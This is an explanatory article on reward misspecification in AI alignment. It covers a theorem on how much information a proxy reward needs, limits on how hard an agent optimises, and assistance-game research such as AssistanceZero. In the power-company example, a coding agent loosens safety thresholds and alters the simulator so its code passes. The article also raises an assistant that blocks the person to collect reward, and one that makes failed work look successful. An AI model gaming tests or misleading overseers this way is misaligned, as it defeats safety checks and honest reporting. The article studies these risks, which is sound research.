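Here v is the average true reward from pursuing the best unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability v. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The attainability p is the highest of these chances.

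The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Suppose the outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, and only one group, chosen at random, will be possible. The agent will produce whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward. To make that outcome safe, the designer has to get the top of the ranking right in nearly all 1,000 groups. If knowing about one group reveals nothing about another, this takes about 1,000 times as much information as one group would.

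For example, with V† = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 billion bits about the true reward, or about 290 megabytes. If the chance is one in 10¹⁵, the minimum is about 290 terabytes.

Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers in practice. For a coding agent whose outcomes are whole histories of prompts, data and test logs, they estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

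The estimate of terabytes seems too high for this purpose. The divergence grows with the information needed to find any safe outcome, which may be far less than the information needed to describe one exactly. For the divergence to reach even one terabyte at V† = 0.5, v would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion). The attainability of an exact history could still be small enough to make the total enormous, but nobody has measured either quantity.

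### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Learning that Alice dislikes one route through lava would then give no evidence about any other. The theorem also assumes that how good an outcome is is unrelated to whether the agent can bring it about.

The paper relaxes the first assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, but the rewards of different cells are still independent. The same formula holds, with p now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a cell (in an environment without randomness). Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly changes the answer, because similar outcomes will tend to be possible or impossible together.

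The value of p depends heavily on whether the outcomes in a cell tend to be possible or impossible together. Suppose a cell holds a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being possible. If they are all possible or all impossible, p stays at one in a thousand. If their chances are independent, the agent can almost certainly reach one of them, so p is close to 1 and the minimum in the earlier example falls to 2.3 bits. Real outcomes are probably somewhere in between. An agent asked for a tidy garden can arrange the pebbles in many equally good ways, but an outcome that requires rain may be impossible however the other details vary.

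IRD usually assumes much stronger connections between outcomes than this. With ten features and five possible weights for each, about 23 bits specify the true reward completely. The theorem's large numbers don't apply in that case, but safety then depends on having the right features, as with mud and grass.

When the theorem's assumptions do hold, it still applies to IRD if the agent ends up maximising a single inferred reward, because however the agent interprets Alice's proxy, it can't extract more information about her wishes than the proxy contains. The theorem doesn't directly cover a planner that avoids the worst of many sampled rewards, or an agent that keeps asking questions. Marklund and colleagues see continued learning about preferences as a promising way to reduce the risk, because a designer could then respond to what the agent does instead of specifying everything in advance.

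Marklund and colleagues also give a more concrete example, in which a power company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Engineers could rule out that trick once they knew about it, but there may be too many others to list.

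### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Marklund and colleagues prove that a flawed proxy can still be useful to an agent with limited capabilities. They limit the agent by penalising it for moving away from the harmless baseline behaviour. It maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the baseline)

where λ sets how hard it optimises. The solution has the same exponential form as the IRD designer model. The agent chooses each behaviour with its baseline probability multiplied by exp(λ × expected proxy reward), so λ plays the role of β.

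According to a result called Goldilocks' Law, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit and some value of λ make the agent better than the baseline. This requires only that the best uninformed behaviours aren't always equally good in the real environment. In the earlier table, an agent that compared 1,000 plans was at about the right level.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but it doesn't give a way to find it or guarantee a large gain. In the table, the right number of plans depends on how common the harmful ones are, which neither Alice nor the agent knows.

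Developers already use similar limits when they train language models with rewards. They often penalise a model for drifting too far from the original, or stop training early. But any such limit also reduces how far the agent can outperform people.

### Reasons for optimism

In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell named two major challenges for machines that learn what people want. People behave so irrationally that their preferences could be very hard to reconstruct, and those preferences change. Russell was still optimistic, and suggested that machines could learn which kinds of preference change people find acceptable.

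Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science could conceivably solve the problem of separating what people want from their mistakes, but that scientists will more likely conclude the question was badly defined. Useful agents might still be possible in that case. Quanta Magazine reported Christiano's hope that AI systems could answer questions about what is good as well as people do, and keep improving their answers as people do.

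Shah, too, described to Filan a broader approach, in which an agent asked to design a city might read about urban planning, survey future residents and check its plans with the person who asked. It would learn very little by watching that person try to design a city. Shah was fairly confident that learning a reward from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work. A comment on *IRL in General Environments* similarly says that researchers at Russell's centre in Berkeley aren't trying to extract "the one true utility function", although a reply objects that Russell still gives that impression.

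Some kinds of evidence help separate mistakes from goals. The Quanta article describes Bayesian T-REX, in which people rank demonstrations from worse to better. The algorithm looks for what becomes more common as the demonstrations improve, and it can infer the objective of an Atari game without seeing a perfect demonstration. The ranking adds a judgement about which behaviour is better, which Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone does not provide. Rankings can contain mistakes too, but people often recognise a good result that they couldn't produce themselves.

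The strongest evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose assistant helps a person build a house without knowing what it should look like. The game has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier studies had fewer than 20. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

Standard reinforcement learning did badly here because most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict both the goal and the person's next move, then uses those predictions to search through possible plans. With a simulated person, it built 27% of the target house, compared with 7% for the best version of standard reinforcement learning. It also cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158, while the pair finished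 more of the house than the person did alone.

Real people also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than when they worked alone, and they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, much as developers first train chatbots, scored 1.7, and the expert scored 4.0. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant often removed the others.

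The study answers the objection that planning under uncertainty about someone's goal is too hard to compute for complex tasks. It also shows that a model based on five people can be good enough to help others. But the game avoids the main difficulty, because the assistant's predictions can represent every possible house and so the true goal is always among its hypotheses. The researchers also assigned the goals. The assistant was less helpful than a human expert, so the study doesn't show what would happen with an assistant far better than the people it serves.

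In one variant, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, to help standard reinforcement learning. They warn that this small change to the assistance game's reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models. One model, possibly trained further on real conversations, would play a person with a task, and the assistant would have to work out the task by talking to it. Another model, which knows the task, would judge the result. The assistant would then gain less from making failed work look successful than it does when the person it fooled gives the score.

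Language models could be much better models of people than the exponential rule. Their training text includes many people explaining what they wanted and where they went wrong, and behaviour alone doesn't supply those judgements. The judgements vary with culture and with how someone asks the question, so a language model would learn the disagreements as well. An assistant trained with people simulated by a language model would learn to correct the mistakes those simulated people make. If they never forget to mention lava, the assistant would get no practice with designers who do.
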